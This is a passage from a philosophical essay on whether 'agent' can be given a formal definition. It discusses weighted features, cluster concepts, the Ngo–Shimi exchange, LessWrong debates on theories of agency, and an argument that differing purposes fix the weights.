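The weights may also shift with context. Fokt argued this about art, and biologists give self-maintenance far more weight than economists do. But this alone doesn't rule out a formal definition. The height that counts as tall differs for jockeys and basketball players, but we could still define "tall" as being in the tallest tenth of one's group. We could also write the weights as a function of context. The hard part is specifying the contexts and the weights for each. If we had to ask biologists for the weights each time, the function would record their decisions without explaining them.

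Finally, new cases may change the concept. The exemplar model uses an exact formula, but its result for the thermostat changed when someone remembered one more agent. Courts extend words in this way too. If one judge decides that an electric scooter is a vehicle, that changes how the next judge should treat an electric skateboard. One could define "agent" as it is used today, but the definition would soon be out of date.

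These replies make the account harder to test, because the more the list of features, the weights and the remembered cases can change, the fewer judgements count against it. A theorist who can always add a feature after the fact can fit any verdict about the thermostat, so the account doesn't predict any particular one.

### Clusters, core concepts and better theories

Ngo lists six abilities without settling which combinations are enough for agency, and he argues that we should not expect a fundamental definition of it. He compares agency to tables, democracy, knowledge and morality, which philosophers have failed to define for centuries. He recommends treating agency as a "nebulous cluster of traits", working out which traits are useful to include and how they interact, and then analysing each trait in the same way. He wants to find the traits that make an AI system much more dangerous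 but only slightly more capable, so that developers can train systems without them.

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, replied that there is probably a core concept of goal-directedness, close to the human case, which people can adapt to different uses. He thought that finding this core first and then fitting it to AI safety would be more efficient than starting from the danger. His model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on knowledge and causation, in which Halpern formalises an idea and then adjusts it to suit a particular problem, even if the result departs from ordinary language. Shimi accepted much of what Ngo said about clusters, and they disagreed mainly about whether the versions for different uses have enough in common to make the core worth looking for.

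Some informal ideas have turned out to have exact definitions, so Ngo's comparison with tables and democracy isn't decisive. Before the 1930s, mathematicians had only a rough notion of a calculation that someone could do by following rules. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing then defined it in very different ways, but their definitions cover exactly the same calculations, which is a large part of why nearly everyone accepts them. Formal accounts of agency haven't converged. Two things can rank in opposite orders on persistence and plasticity, and the definitions of an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues, Flint and Yudkowsky agreed clearly on only three of ten cases. This is evidence against a single core, but not strong evidence, because people have been writing formal accounts of agency for only a few decades.

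A formal version may also leave out what made the idea matter. tsvibt (2023), in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, gives the example of making an AI system safe by making it honest. Someone might replace honesty with a second program that reads facts out of the system. This is clearer, but the second program might miss something, and the original idea was that an honest system could hide nothing. tsvibt thinks that our concepts of agency, goals and wanting are all inadequate and that we have to revise them together, since each depends on the others. The marble's perfect score is a small example, since the formula measures how well a goal predicts behaviour but not whatever makes us deny that a marble wants anything.

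The post *"Dirty concepts" in AI alignment discourses* suggests keeping several exact definitions of "agency", which AI safety researchers sometimes use in the sense of reinforcement learning (training by reward), sometimes in the biologists' sense and sometimes in the philosophers'. It summarises a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin, who found that cognitive scientists often introduce papers with broad claims about "working memory" and then measure something much narrower. He proposed cataloguing the narrow definitions instead of insisting on one.

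The sharpest disagreement is about what a better theory would look like. *We are confused about agency*, the post that started the 2026 LessWrong discussion, argues against a slogan popular among researchers who want a mathematical theory of agents before anyone builds much more powerful AI. It holds, with about 65 per cent confidence, that "confused" is the wrong description. The post compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but also many different mechanisms. On this view, maximizing expected utility describes ideal agents quite well, but there is no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited time and memory, and different theories may describe different aspects of them.

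One commenter replied that the flaws in expected utility theory suggest that a much better theory remains to be found, as the flaws in older ideas of space and time led to Einstein's. Another added that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. The author pointed out that this requirement limits what a unified theory could be like but doesn't show that one exists. A harder objection to answer was that biologists before Darwin could also have pointed to a large and well-organised body of knowledge, and they would have been wrong to think that they had the concepts they needed.

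Even a unified theory of agency might not provide a definition. Darwin's theory unified biology, but biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive. So someone can expect a unified theory and still think that "agent" is a cluster concept. Someone who expects several partial theories can also accept an exact definition within each.

### The argument that survives

The argument from degrees fails because a formal definition can assign numbers. There is a better argument that relies on how the features are related:

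1. Agency involves several features that can vary separately.
2. When two things each have more of a different feature, we can say which is more of an agent only by weighting the features.
3. People's purposes in using the word determine the weights, and those purposes differ.
4. So no single formula gives the right answer for every purpose.

This is compatible with an exact formula for each purpose, such as one for biologists and another for safety regulators. It also doesn't depend on agency coming in degrees, since the bacterium and the chess program would be just as hard to rank if every feature were simply present or absent. And if the features always rose and fell together, agency could come in many degrees and every choice of weights would still rank things in the same order, as in the comparison by Miehling and colleagues.

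The premise about purposes is the most open to dispute. If agents turned out to share a mechanism, as dogs share an ancestry, the mechanism would determine how much each feature counts, and a biologist and a regulator who weighted the features differently could not both be right. Someone who expects a better theory of agency is in effect predicting that researchers will find such a mechanism. The measures of MacDermott and colleagues and of Lee and McShea don't show whether one exists, because they measure only behaviour, not what produces it.
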